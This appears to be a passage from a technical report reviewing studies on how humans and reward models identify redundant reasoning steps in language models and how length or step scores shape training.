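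For unnecessary steps, the disputed cases matter most. If their employer discarded the 12 steps Ann and Ben disagreed on, kappa would rise from 0.33 to 1, and the data would contain 4 unnecessary steps and 84 needed ones. The 4 would probably be obvious waste such as exact repeats, while the discarded 12 would include the checks, restatements and failed attempts that a reward has to deal with in practice. A reward model trained on the remaining data would have no guidance on such steps, and a test set filtered in the same way wouldn't reveal the gap. In REVEAL, Jacovi and colleagues set aside the 18 per cent of answers with at least one disputed step and test automatic checkers only on the rest, but they publish the disputed answers separately so that other researchers can study them.

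Showing annotators a model's explanation can correct oversights. In the computer-use study, one annotator at first trusted the agent's search for a Porsche because it had set all the right filters. The annotator then learned from the model's explanation that a cheaper car was still visible in the results, which they could check. But across both questions, 57 of the 59 judgements that annotators changed were changed to match the model's. On process, annotators agreed with each other no more often after seeing the explanations than before.

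*ReasonScaffold* (Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava, 2026) reports a much larger effect on a different task. Annotators labelled 500 remarks from conversations. They then saw a model's reasoning about each remark, but not the label it chose, and could revise their own labels. Kappa rose from 0.76 to 0.98 for whether a remark was positive, negative or neutral, and from 0.73 to 0.85 for whether it expressed an opinion. The annotators changed only about 1 per cent of their labels.

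In the first task, kappa rose from 0.76 to 0.98, although annotators changed only 0.74 per cent of labels. A changed label can settle at most one disagreement between two people, so the raw agreement of an average pair can have risen by no more than about 1.5 percentage points. For so small a rise to increase kappa that much, one label must have made up roughly 96 per cent or more of the total. The large jump would then be another effect of rare labels. Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava warn that higher agreement need not mean greater correctness. They also had no comparison group that reviewed its labels without the explanations.

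If annotators read a model's explanation that a check was wasted because the answer was already right, they learn how the chain ended and also see the model's criterion for whether a step is necessary. Annotators who accept both will agree with each other more, but a developer could no longer use their labels as an independent check on that model's judgements. Researchers can reduce this problem by recording annotators' judgements before showing them any explanation, as both studies did, and by publishing those first judgements with the revised ones.

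## Whether readers can tell which steps the model needed

Annotators can agree completely about which steps were unnecessary and still be wrong about which ones the model needed. Researchers measure agreement by comparing one person's labels with another's, but to measure accuracy they have to compare the labels with what the model does when they change its text. Low agreement does limit accuracy, because when two people disagree about a yes-or-no label, one of them must be wrong. Ann and Ben disagreed about 12 steps in 100, so they made at least 12 errors between them, and their average accuracy can't have been above 94 per cent. It could have been lower, because they could both have been wrong about any of the 88 steps they agreed on.

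### A test with 80 readers

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) is the most direct test of human accuracy. Levy and colleagues had two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3, write chains of thought for 15 school problems from GSM8K. In each chain they chose a target sentence, deleted one earlier sentence, and had the model write the target sentence again. The model always chose its most probable token, so any change had to come from the deletion. Another language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences on a scale up to 10. Levy and colleagues counted a rating of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and ignored ratings in between. They checked 200 ratings by hand and found them all accurate.

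Each question showed participants the problem and the chain up to the target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. Only one of the four changed the target when deleted, and participants had to identify it. As a hint, they saw the beginning of the sentence the model wrote in the target's place. Eighty native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree each answered 50 questions, and the higher scorers received bonuses.

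Participants were right 29.0 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12 to 48 per cent. Neither a scientific background nor familiarity with chains of thought made a detectable difference, and people who spent longer on a question did no better. The standard error across participants is about one percentage point, so the small margin over guessing is probably real for these 50 questions, but a different 50 might have produced a different result.

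The average combines very different results for the two models. Participants were right 37.8 per cent of the time on chains by DeepSeek-R1 but only 20.9 per cent on chains by Qwen-3, which is worse than guessing. Guessing wouldn't produce a score reliably below chance, so participants were probably applying a consistent idea of how one sentence leads to another, which fitted DeepSeek-R1's chains better than Qwen-3's.

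On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence. Levy and colleagues give the accuracy of these popular choices as 42 per cent in the abstract but 40 per cent in the body of the paper. The 40 per cent figure is almost certainly right, because it matches 10 correct choices out of 25, and no whole number of correct choices gives 42 per cent. Random choices would get 10 or more right about 7 per cent of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the popular choices were better than chance.

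In one question, a shopper buys 16 glasses priced at 5 dollars, with every second glass at 60 per cent of that price. DeepSeek-R1 works out that a pair costs 8 dollars and eight pairs cost 64, then writes "Wait, is that right?" Most participants thought this self-check depended on the sentence that calculated the reduced price. It actually depended on the chain's opening words 17 sentences earlier, "Okay, let's see," which almost any annotator would mark as unnecessary. Without them, the model went straight on to state the total.

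The opening was unnecessary for the answer, though, since 64 dollars is correct. The experiment's main limit is that it tests whether readers can tell which sentence influenced a later one, not which sentences the model needed to solve the problem. Both models solved all 15 problems, and they may have been able to do so without most of what they wrote.

The test of influence is also very sensitive. In a problem about a vacuum cleaner seller, the target sentence introduces a variable. After the deletion, the model first goes over the sales again, but it might well have introduced the variable one sentence later. Because the model always takes its most probable token, a tiny change in two nearly equal probabilities can replace one sensible sentence with another.

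Deletion can also miss the source of a fact when the fact appears twice. In a problem about a runner, the target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." One of the options stated that distance, but so did the problem, so the model didn't need the option. The correct choice was a remark about breaking the problem down step by step. A participant who chose the sentence with the distance would have understood the logic and still got the question wrong.

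The experiment is therefore good evidence that readers can't predict how a deletion will affect the next sentence, but much weaker evidence about whether they could identify steps the model could skip and still reach the answer.

### Judging effects on the answer

Du and colleagues measured how steps affected the answer, but all their judges were models. They collected 1,800 responses to 180 mathematics problems from each of three Qwen3 models with thinking mode off. They then estimated each step's advantage, meaning how much the step changed the model's chance of reaching its final answer.

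With 50 continuations from each point between steps, these estimates are rough. Du and colleagues calculate that a comparison of two neighbouring points could in the worst case reliably detect only changes of about 0.28 or more, and that detecting a change of 0.1 would take about 392 continuations at each point. They therefore assume that the chance of reaching the answer stays level for a while and then jumps, which lets them pool all the continuations on either side of a jump. A step counts as consequential if it meets three conditions:

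- a statistical procedure finds a jump at that step
- the jump is larger than 0.1 with a probability of at least 95 per cent
- the data place the jump at that step and no other.

The procedure found 17,310 jumps, of which 7,563 met all the conditions. These labels seem stable. When Du and colleagues selected steps using half of the continuations and tested them on the other half, 97 to 99 per cent of the steps still qualified.

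Consequential steps are rare, and they were rarer still with thinking on, at about 0.5 per cent of steps for Qwen3-1.7B. One reason is that the rule is strict. In simulations, the procedure found only about half of all jumps of 0.15 in the chance of success. A second reason is that the models were often likely to succeed before they wrote anything. With thinking on, 61 per cent of the small model's responses stayed more likely than not to end correctly from the first step onward, compared with 24 per cent with thinking off. The procedure also handles gradual change badly. When the simulated chance of success rose evenly over five steps, it usually credited only one of them.

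Du and colleagues then tested whether a judge could identify the consequential steps by reading. Four Qwen models saw the problem, the correct answer, the whole response and one step at a time, and estimated each step's advantage. Du and colleagues also trained critics by fine-tuning the same four models on the measured probabilities. They ranked the steps by each judge's estimates and scored each ranking on a scale where a perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one gets about 0.02. Even a perfect judge could not score 1, because the labels are estimates. To find a realistic maximum, or noise ceiling, they used half of the continuations to predict labels based on the other half, which scored about 0.6.

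The best prompted judge scored 0.065 on the main test set and 0.080 on a separate set of competition problems. The critics did better, but their results depended on whether the response reached the right answer. In the main test set, they scored 0.28 to 0.30 on incorrect responses, about half of the ceiling, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on correct ones, 10 to 20 per cent of the ceiling. Among the 0.5 per cent of steps that the stronger critics ranked highest, 55 to 60 per cent were consequential in incorrect responses, close to the best that the noise allows, compared with 8 to 16 per cent in correct responses, where the ceiling was 72 per cent.

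The poor results on correct responses matter more here, because people looking for wasted steps will mostly look in solutions that worked. However, part of the gap between correct and incorrect responses may be an artefact, because the consequential step in an incorrect response is often the one that states the final answer, and a critic can learn to spot that step without following the reasoning. When Du and colleagues used the chance of a *correct* answer instead of the chance of the model's own answer, the critics did worse overall, but compared with random ranking they did at least as well on correct responses as on incorrect ones. They fell well short of the ceiling on both measures.

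Human annotators read the same text as these judges, but usually without the thousands of measured examples that the critics trained on. Untrained readers probably wouldn't do much better, but Du and colleagues did not test any. They have published their continuations, so other researchers could have people label the same responses and compare the labels with the measurements.

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, gave a model judge what looks like an easier task. They called a step important if the model that wrote the reasoning could no longer answer correctly without it, and asked Gemini-2.5-Pro to sort a balanced set of important and removable steps. Gemini was right at most 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Small classifiers that read the internal activations of the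 model that wrote the reasoning were right at least 80 per cent of the time. The labels came from a method that also uses that model's internals, which could favour the classifiers, so Nikankin and colleagues repeated the test with other labels.

They also removed steps one by one for as long as the model could still answer, either in an order based on Gemini's judgements or in random order. Gemini's order left more steps in place in all ten combinations of model and dataset. On one set of problems, for instance, GPT-OSS-20B kept 31.7 per cent of its steps with Gemini's order and 26.2 per cent with random order. The random procedure considered every step for removal, which may have helped it, but a judge with a good sense of which steps mattered should still have removed more.

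### What each intervention can show

The share of steps that count as important varies widely between these tests. About 2 per cent were consequential by Du and colleagues' measure, whereas Nikankin and colleagues' best method kept between 18 and 31 per cent, after they had already cut everything following the point at which the model could answer. A reader's accuracy therefore depends on which intervention is used to decide which steps were needed.

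Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, compared several interventions on the same 20 chains by a 14-billion-parameter model, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten hard mathematics problems. In one test, they interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately, repeating this 100 times per sentence. Calculations changed the answers most. In another test, they let the model continue 100 times with a sentence and 100 times without it, and compared the results only where the sentence the model wrote instead had a different meaning. In that test, sentences that made a plan or reconsidered earlier work had a larger effect than calculations.

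The results differ because a plan has little effect until the model carries it out. One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counts four binary digits for each of the five sixes, which would give 20, but the leading six needs only three, so the answer is 19. In the thirteenth sentence, the model starts converting the number to decimal, which eventually leads it to 19. Accuracy in the continuations rose sharply at that sentence, but demanding an immediate answer did not reveal the sentence's importance because the model had not yet done the conversion.

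Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured how its predictions for each later sentence changed. The results had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those from the continuations. The two should differ somewhat, because blocking attention measures direct effects, while continuations also include effects that pass through other sentences. Still, a reader who predicted one measure perfectly would often be wrong about the other.

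Human labels may understate the importance of plans. In OpenAI's example from PRM800K, the annotator gave a neutral label to the plan to factorise both numbers, although the rest of the solution relied on it. But 20 chains from one model can't show that plans usually matter, and a language model, not a person, sorted the sentences into types.

Zhao and colleagues score each step by combining two ways of altering the numbers in a chain, and call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH, nearly 60 per cent of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with nearly 30 per cent for the larger Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the decorative steps were calculations, perhaps partly because calculations are so common. The scoring method makes the model answer immediately, so it can miss steps that matter only through what the model would have written next. Zhao and colleagues also deleted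 sentences that had no numbers to alter, so the scores of plans and calculations aren't strictly comparable.

When a model gave a wrong answer despite a correct self-check, researchers could recover the right answer in up to about 51 per cent of cases by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activations while it processed the check. The wording of the check was the same with and without this change, so whether it affected the answer depended on how the model processed it, which a reader can't see.

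| Intervention | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a sentence and rewrite a later one (Levy and colleagues) | Influence on that later sentence | Whether the answer would change |
| Continue from before and after a step (Du and colleagues) | Change in the chance of reaching the answer | Steps that the model would have written anyway |
| Continue from a sentence with a different meaning (Bogdan and colleagues) | Total effect, including through later sentences | Sentences for which the model rarely writes an alternative |
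| Block attention to a sentence (Bogdan and colleagues) | Direct use by later sentences | Normal behaviour, because the model never meets such input in ordinary use |
| Alter numbers and demand an answer (Zhao and colleagues) | Whether the immediate answer relies on those numbers | Effects through text not yet written |
| Remove as many steps as possible and demand an answer (Nikankin and colleagues) | A small set of steps that is enough | Other sets that would also be enough |

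### Were the annotators asked about the model?

Annotators could fairly object that this is the wrong test, because they were asked to judge whether the reasoning was good, not which steps caused the model's answer. A teacher who crosses out a repeated line in a pupil's work makes no claim about how the pupil reached the answer. For the same reason, Levy and colleagues' results don't show how well people judge the quality of reasoning. Their participants were asked about causes and might have been much better at recognising a badly organised solution.

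However, some instructions nearly require annotators to judge causes. DeltaBench's annotators had to judge whether a section could help lead to the right answer, which is hard to do without assuming something about how the model uses its text. The strength of the objection also depends on what the developer does with the labels.

Relying on readers' labels works if the developer uses them to shorten what a user sees after the model has finished. Removing steps at that point can't affect the model's answer, so it only matters whether the reader misses them. It also works if the labels are for grading proofs or improving explanations written for students, where the aim is to judge or improve the text itself.

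It mostly fails if the developer trains the same model to stop writing the marked steps. The annotator may have meant only that a good solution doesn't need the step, but the training removes it whether or not the model needs it. Suppose two of a chain's 100 steps are consequential, and an annotator who can't tell which they are marks 30 steps as unnecessary. There is about an even chance that the 30 include at least one of the two. The developer can measure accuracy after training and stop if it falls. This is a sensible precaution, but it detects damage only on the test problems and doesn't identify which labels caused it. Measured advantage wouldn't be a safe substitute for the labels either, as the Boolean case shows.

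If the developer instead uses the shortened chains to train a different model, they can't determine which steps that model needs from the labels or from measurements on the original model. A weaker model may need steps that the original could have skipped, so the developer would have to test the new model.

The objection fails completely if someone uses the labels to explain or monitor the model, for example by treating a step marked "unnecessary" as one the model ignored. That is a claim about what caused the model's behavior, whatever instructions the annotators received. An auditor who skipped every such step could miss one that changed what the model did next. Asking more annotators would not necessarily help, because the most popular choice in Levy and colleagues' experiment was usually wrong even when most participants agreed on it.

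## Models trained to predict human redundancy labels

There are too few human redundancy labels to use directly as a reward. PRM800K covers about 75,000 solutions, but during reinforcement learning a model keeps writing new ones, which need scores before anyone has labeled them. Developers therefore have to train a reward model to predict the labels.

### Turning three labels into two scores

The main example is ReasonEval, which Xia and colleagues trained on PRM800K. It outputs the probabilities that a step is positive, neutral or negative, whereas most reward models return a single number. It makes this prediction at the last token of each step, because by then it has processed the whole step. Training uses only the predictions at those tokens.

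Two scores follow from the probabilities for step $i$:

$$S^{i}_{\text{validity}} = p^{i}_{\text{positive}} + p^{i}_{\text{neutral}}, \qquad S^{i}_{\text{redundancy}} = p^{i}_{\text{neutral}}.$$

A solution's validity score is the lowest among its steps, and its redundancy score is the highest. Suppose a train travels 150 kilometres in 2 hours, and the question is how far it goes in 5 hours at the same speed. The probabilities below are invented.

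| Step | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Validity | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The train covers 150 km in 2 hours. | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 2. Its speed is 150 / 2 = 75 km/h. | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| 3. In 5 hours it covers 5 × 75 = 375 km. | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The solution's validity is 0.90, from step 3, and its redundancy is 0.65, from step 1. Xia and colleagues count a step or solution as redundant if its redundancy score is above 0.15, so they would flag this solution for restating the question. Repeating the restatement five times would probably leave the solution's redundancy score about the same, because the maximum doesn't depend on how many steps are redundant.

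They describe the redundancy score as measuring a step's usefulness given that the step is valid, but the formula doesn't quite do this. A step with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 (in the order of the table) gets the same redundancy score as one with 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. But if the steps are valid, the chance of redundancy is 75 per cent for the first and 33 per cent for the second.

### How well ReasonEval predicts the labels

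To test the redundancy score, Xia and colleagues used 300 solutions from PRM800K's test set, 150 with redundant steps and 150 without. To test error detection, they used 159 solutions by other models, 83 of which contained a mistake that undergraduates had located. All 159 reached the right answer, so an evaluator couldn't find the mistakes by checking the final answer.

They report the area under the curve (AUC), which for redundancy is the chance that a randomly chosen redundant step scores higher than a randomly chosen non-redundant one. Guessing gives 50 per cent and a perfect ranking gives 100. AUC needs no threshold, so it is useful for comparing evaluators whose scores use different scales. The table gives the AUC for single steps.

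| Evaluator | Errors | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval, built on WizardMath-7B-V1.1 | 89.5 | 72.2 |
| ReasonEval, built on Llemma-34B | 92.8 | 67.3 |
| Math-Shepherd, trained on automatic correctness labels | 77.2 | 53.0 |

Every version of ReasonEval was much better at finding errors than at finding redundancy. The best error result was 92.8 and the best redundancy result was 72.2, though they came from different versions. For whole solutions, the best AUC for redundancy was only 65.6.

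An AUC of 72 is less useful for training than it sounds, because most steps are probably not redundant. Suppose that 100 steps in 1,000 are redundant, and that the scores for redundant and non-redundant steps follow bell curves of the same width. A threshold that catches 50 of the redundant steps would also flag about 180 of the others. If training penalized every flagged step, nearly four in five penalties would fall on steps that are not redundant. With an AUC of 92.8, a threshold that catches 50 redundant steps would flag only about 18 of the others.

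Xia and colleagues attribute this gap to the ambiguity of redundancy, though several other explanations also fit. If annotators disagree about which steps are redundant, no model can predict their labels perfectly. However, nobody else labelled the same 300 solutions, so we don't know how close 72.2 is to the best possible score.

The labels may be poor examples of redundancy even if the concept is clear, because PRM800K's neutral label also covers subtly misleading steps, and its screening test for annotators was about errors. ReasonEval also scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it can't account for whether a later step uses the result. This seriously limits how well it can predict logical necessity, though the limitation matters less if annotators also judged each step before reading on.

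A lack of mathematical skill seems a less likely cause. Versions of ReasonEval built on models that were better at mathematics found more errors but were not noticeably better at finding redundancy, and the largest version had the lowest step-level AUC for redundancy. Xia and colleagues suggest that the developers of these base models cared more about correctness than efficiency. Unfamiliar material doesn't explain the gap either, since the redundancy test came from the same dataset as the training labels and the error test didn't.

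### Selecting training data with the scores

Xia and colleagues also used ReasonEval to choose examples for another model to imitate. This is probably the closest published work to training a model on human redundancy labels. They started with 10,000 GPT-3.5-turbo solutions to MATH problems. One filter removed solutions with a redundancy score above 0.15, and another removed those with a validity score below 0.5. They then trained Mistral-7B on what remained and tested it on MATH. For comparison, they also trained Mistral-7B on three random samples of the same size and averaged the results.

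| Training solutions | Share kept | Accuracy | Redundancy score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 22.2% | 27.4 | 723 |
| Redundancy filter | 71.9% | 21.8% | 22.1 | 682 |
| Random, same size | 71.9% | 20.3% | 28.0 | 746 |
| Validity filter | 76.7% | 22.0% | 26.4 | 700 |
| Random, same size | 76.7% | 20.1% | 27.4 | 766 |
| Both filters | 56.7% | 22.0% | 22.5 | 701 |
| Random, same size | 56.7% | 20.0% | 27.6 | 740 |

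The redundancy filter kept accuracy close to that of the full set and made the model's solutions 6 per cent shorter. But it's hard to credit the redundancy labels with the shortening. Compared with training on random samples of the same size, the redundancy filter shortened solutions by 8.7 per cent and the validity filter, which ignores redundancy, shortened them by 8.6 per cent. Adding the redundancy filter to the validity filter didn't shorten them further.

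Both filters may have worked partly by removing long solutions. They reject a solution if any one of its steps scores badly enough, so a long solution has more chances to fail. If ReasonEval wrongly flagged 3 per cent of steps at random, it would reject 14 per cent of five-step solutions and 46 per cent of twenty-step ones. A model trained on the remaining solutions would tend to write less even if the scores carried no information. Filtering by length alone would have tested this, but Xia and colleagues don't report doing so.

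The fall in the redundancy score from 27.4 to 22.1 is also weak evidence, because ReasonEval did both the filtering and the final scoring. People did not judge whether the new solutions contained fewer unnecessary steps.

### What a model learns from correctness alone

Math-Shepherd's AUC of 53.0 for redundancy is close to guessing, and its training explains why. Suppose that a process reward model learns from labels $y$ that are 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one. Write $r(s,a)$ for its score, between 0 and 1, for step $a$ after the text $s$. Training typically minimises the average of

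$$-y\log r(s,a) - (1-y)\log\big(1-r(s,a)\big),$$

and the score that achieves this is the probability that the step is correct, $P(y=1 \mid s,a)$. For the calculation 150 / 2 = 75, that probability is nearly 1. For an exact repeat of the calculation two lines later, it is also nearly 1. As the model gets better at its task, the two scores move closer together. More training data or a larger model wouldn't help, because the labels don't distinguish the two steps.

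Math-Shepherd's labels come from sampled continuations rather than judgements of each step, but they have the same weakness. If the model would succeed 90 per cent of the time both before and after an idle step, the step gets a high score because of the work before it. Subtracting the success rate before the step from the rate after it would give the step's advantage, which is zero. But the derivation may still need a step with zero advantage, as the Boolean case showed.

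Human labels don't solve the problem if developers discard the distinction that annotators made. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) describes a model that other researchers trained on PRM800K after merging the neutral label with the positive one. When Pisano and Navigli kept the three labels separate and trained the same base model to predict a graded score, its average result on a test of finding errors rose from 56.5 to 60.6. They changed both the labels and the training objective, so either change could be responsible for the improvement.

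*PRMBench* instead suggests reducing the proportion of neutral steps in the training data. If a developer counts neutral steps as correct, having fewer of them would mean fewer examples that teach the model to approve redundant steps, but it still wouldn't show the model which steps to penalise.

A reward model trained only on correctness may still give some redundant steps low scores by accident. Xia and colleagues found higher redundancy scores in solutions that ended in wrong answers, and suggest that models make more aimless attempts when they are unsure. A reward model could learn to give hesitant steps low scores because hesitation often accompanies mistakes. It could then also penalise a useful check that sounds hesitant.

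### Tests with inserted redundancy

Few datasets contain human redundancy labels, so later tests mostly use existing solutions with redundant steps added. For *PRMBench*, GPT-4o edited correct solutions from PRM800K, adding steps that a reader could remove without affecting correctness. The redundancy test has 758 solutions, which average 15.3 steps, 2.0 of them redundant. The whole benchmark also covers circular reasoning and several types of error. Volunteers examined a tenth of it and judged more than 92 per cent of the edits to be correct.

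The benchmark's score is the average of two F1 scores, one for redundant steps and one for non-redundant steps. An F1 score is high only if the evaluator finds most steps of that kind and seldom mislabels other steps as that kind. An evaluator that labelled every step non-redundant would get about 93 for the non-redundant steps and 0 for the redundant ones, or 46.5 overall.

| Evaluator | Redundant steps flagged | Other steps approved | Score |
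|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 47.1% | 90.9% | 68.5 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 25.1% | 94.0% | 61.0 |
| GPT-4o | 70.4% | 66.5% | 57.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 5.4% | 97.4% | 50.4 |
| Math-Shepherd | 43.7% | 55.6% | 44.0 |

ReasonEval-7B was the best of the 14 open process reward models, even though it missed three quarters of the redundant steps. It was trained on PRM800K, which also supplied the solutions that GPT-4o edited, and this could have given it an advantage. But it also did well on similar tests in biology, chemistry and physics, scoring between 69 and 75, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, one of the strongest models at finding errors, scored between 42 and 45.

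The human score for redundancy was 80.2, slightly below the human scores of 81 to 86 on the benchmark's four main tests of errors. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored between 71 and 79 on the same four tests, at least 20 points above its redundancy score. This is some evidence that ambiguity doesn't explain most of the model's gap. But the human redundancy score comes from one volunteer who read 50 solutions, and inserted steps may be less ambiguous than the ones that PRM800K's annotators labelled neutral.

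Newer reward models have made little progress on this test. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that retraining the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on 12,000 paired examples raised its redundancy score from 49.1 to 51.4 at best. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) reports that its labelling method led to an overall *PRMBench* score about 22 per cent higher than labels from sampled continuations did, but the largest gains were in detecting errors. These papers concern small reward models, so they don't show how well a frontier model from 2026 would do as a judge.

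Pisano and Navigli tried training data in which an allowable step can still lose marks. They generated planning problems, such as sliding-tile puzzles, and used a program to find the shortest solution from each position. A move scores:

- 1 if it belongs to a shortest solution
- 0.75 if it is valid but not part of any shortest solution
- 0.5 if the best continuation has to return to an earlier position
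- 0.25 if the goal can no longer be reached
- 0 if the rules don't allow it.

After further training on this data, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's average score for redundancy and circular reasoning rose from 52.1 to 55.3. The method needs no human judgement because a puzzle has a definite shortest solution, which a mathematics problem usually lacks. But it evaluates moves using information the solver doesn't have, so it penalises sensible exploration.

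Lee and Yu inserted 20,181 steps, covering the five kinds of redundancy described earlier, into 7,473 GSM8K solutions. For example, one original step calculates that ten adults pay 10 × 8 = 80 dollars. The circular version divides 80 by 10 to get 8, multiplies by 10 to get 80 again, and then doubles and halves the total. The table shows the percentage of steps that each evaluator kept. A good evaluator would keep few of the inserted steps and most of the original ones.

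| Evaluator | Exact repeats | Paraphrases | Breakdowns | Circular | Irrelevant | Original steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 66 | 73 | 79 | 48 | 15 | 96–99 |
| ReasonEval-34B | 78 | 73 | 76 | 38 | 3 | 91–96 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 84 | 89 | 91 | 87 | 90 | 95–96 |
| CAID, by Lee and Yu | 0 | 2 | 20 | 2 | 16 | 48–58 |

ReasonEval-34B kept only 3 per cent of the irrelevant remarks, compared with 90 per cent for the Qwen model. The two models differ in more than their labels, but the size of the gap suggests that human neutral labels teach a model something about redundancy. ReasonEval was much worse at spotting exact repeats, the easiest kind of redundancy for a person to recognise. Its training data from PRM800K may include few repeats, or its score for each line may depend largely on the line's content and too little on what came before.

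CAID uses no human labels. It compares each step with the previous step and with the question, and measures how predictable the step is and how much it changes the meaning of the text so far. CAID removes any step that is too similar to the one just before it, and Lee and Yu put each repeat right after the step it copies, so its perfect result on exact repeats is almost automatic. It also flagged about half of the original steps, nearly always for merging rather than deletion. Lee and Yu take this as evidence that human-written solutions contain a lot of compressible text. That may be true, but CAID may instead be flagging too many steps, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody labelled the original steps.

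They also used the evaluators to shorten solutions by Llama-3.1-8B. With CAID, the solutions lost 31 per cent of their tokens and accuracy fell from 82.0 to 81.1 per cent. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the solutions lost only 6 per cent of their tokens, because that model approved almost everything. In a version that deleted steps instead of merging them, removing those that seemed to make little progress cut accuracy to 76.7 per cent. A reward model that predicted the neutral label perfectly could therefore still mark steps that the model solving the problem needs.

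### Does inserted redundancy resemble what models write?

One clear advantage of inserting a step is that the original solution shows the derivation works without it. However, inserted steps differ from naturally redundant ones in ways that could make the tests too easy or too hard.

GPT-4o's additions may stand out because of their style. One of its irrelevant remarks about the adults' tickets calls buying tickets instead of snacks "an interesting financial decision". A model solving the problem would probably not write this, and an evaluator could reject it because it sounds out of place, without checking whether the solution needs it. This may partly explain ReasonEval's good results on irrelevant remarks.

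The unedited steps cause the opposite problem, because both benchmarks treat them as necessary. One *PRMBench* solution contains the original line "Ok, now we just need to compute the sines." An annotator could reasonably have marked it neutral, but the benchmark counts it as a good step, so an evaluator that labelled such lines redundant would lose points.

Natural redundancy also tends to involve uncertainty. A model repeats a calculation because the first attempt might be wrong, or tries a second method before confirming that the first worked. GPT-4o's circular steps resemble such checks, but it inserted them into solutions that were already correct. The tests therefore include checks like the 92 in the earlier pens example that found nothing, and none like the 8 that found an error. An evaluator could score well by penalising every check, and its score wouldn't show that it also penalises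 useful ones.

The solutions are short as well. An evaluator that can compare two neighbouring lines may miss a result that a model derives again 200 lines later. A more realistic test would use long, unedited chains written by models, with labels from several people for each step. DeltaBench already has human judgements of usefulness for such chains, but its sections are much larger than the steps these reward models score.

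## Rewarding shorter reasoning during training

A reward model may score every step, but the training algorithm often needs a single score for the whole chain, so the developer has to choose a rule for combining the step scores. Some rules favour long chains and others short ones, whether or not the steps are necessary.

### Combining step scores

Suppose that one correct chain has five steps and another has ten, and that the reward model gives every step a score of 0.95.

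| Rule | Five steps | Ten steps | Chain with the higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.75 | 9.5 | The longer one |
| Product | 0.77 | 0.60 | The shorter one |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.95 | Neither |

Under the product rule, the ten steps would need to score about 0.975 each to match the five-step chain. The minimum appears unaffected by length here only because all the scores are equal. If each step had an independent 5 per cent chance of scoring below 0.5, 23 per cent of five-step chains would contain such a step, compared with 40 per cent of ten-step chains. But once a chain has one low score, adding any number of higher-scoring steps doesn't lower the reward.

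How much any rule discourages redundant steps depends on how the developer scores neutral ones. Lightman and colleagues counted neutral steps as good and multiplied the scores of all the steps in a solution. In the train example, the opening restatement had a 30 per cent chance of being positive and a 65 per cent chance of being neutral. If neutral counts as good, the restatement scores 0.95, and deleting it raises the product only from 0.82 to 0.86. If neutral counts as bad, it scores 0.30, and deleting it raises the product from 0.23 to 0.77. Counting neutral as bad therefore rewards the model much more for dropping the restatement, but it also penalises neutral plans and failed attempts.

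The choice made little difference to Lightman and colleagues' results, but they only ranked finished solutions and deliberately left reinforcement learning for later work. A slight bias matters more in training, because the model can learn to exploit it. With the product rule, for example, the model could raise its total score by merging ten lines into five whenever the merged lines score above 0.90 each, even if the text gets no shorter.

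### Penalising length

The main rival to step scores is a penalty based on the number of tokens. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, give wrong answers a reward of 0 and correct answers a reward that falls as they get longer:

$$R(x,y) = \mathbf{1}\{y \text{ is correct}\}\left(1-\alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)-\mathrm{mean}(x)}{\mathrm{std}(x)}\right)\right).$$

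The first factor is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the lengths of the model's correct responses to the same problem $x$, and $\sigma$ is the function from the Bradley-Terry model, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The developer chooses $\alpha$, and length has no effect when it is 0. As long as $\alpha$ is below 1, every correct response earns more than $1-\alpha$, so even a very long one earns more than a wrong one. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) explains that comparing lengths within each problem avoids penalising responses to hard problems too heavily, since those problems need more reasoning.

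Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2 and the model writes four responses to one problem. Three are correct, at 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, and one is wrong. The correct responses receive rewards of about 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. The training algorithm then subtracts from each reward the average of the other three. Researchers also call this difference an advantage, but this report uses the term *credit* because the difference applies to a whole response, unlike the advantage of a step. The credits are +0.37, +0.30 and +0.23 for the correct responses and −0.90 for the wrong one. Training therefore makes even the 3,000-token response more likely.

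If the fourth response had also been correct, at 2,000 tokens, the credits would have been +0.08 for the shortest, 0 for the middle two and −0.08 for the longest. Training therefore tends to make a long correct response less likely only on problems that the model already solves reliably.

*Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard* (2026) argues that when a length penalty compares responses within a group, a response that is far too long can still get positive credit if the others are also long. It instead compares each correct response with the shortest correct one the model has ever written for that problem. This standard is stricter, though the shortest response may have been a lucky guess. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) tests other length penalties, including a hard limit and a penalty that grows gradually once a response passes a threshold.

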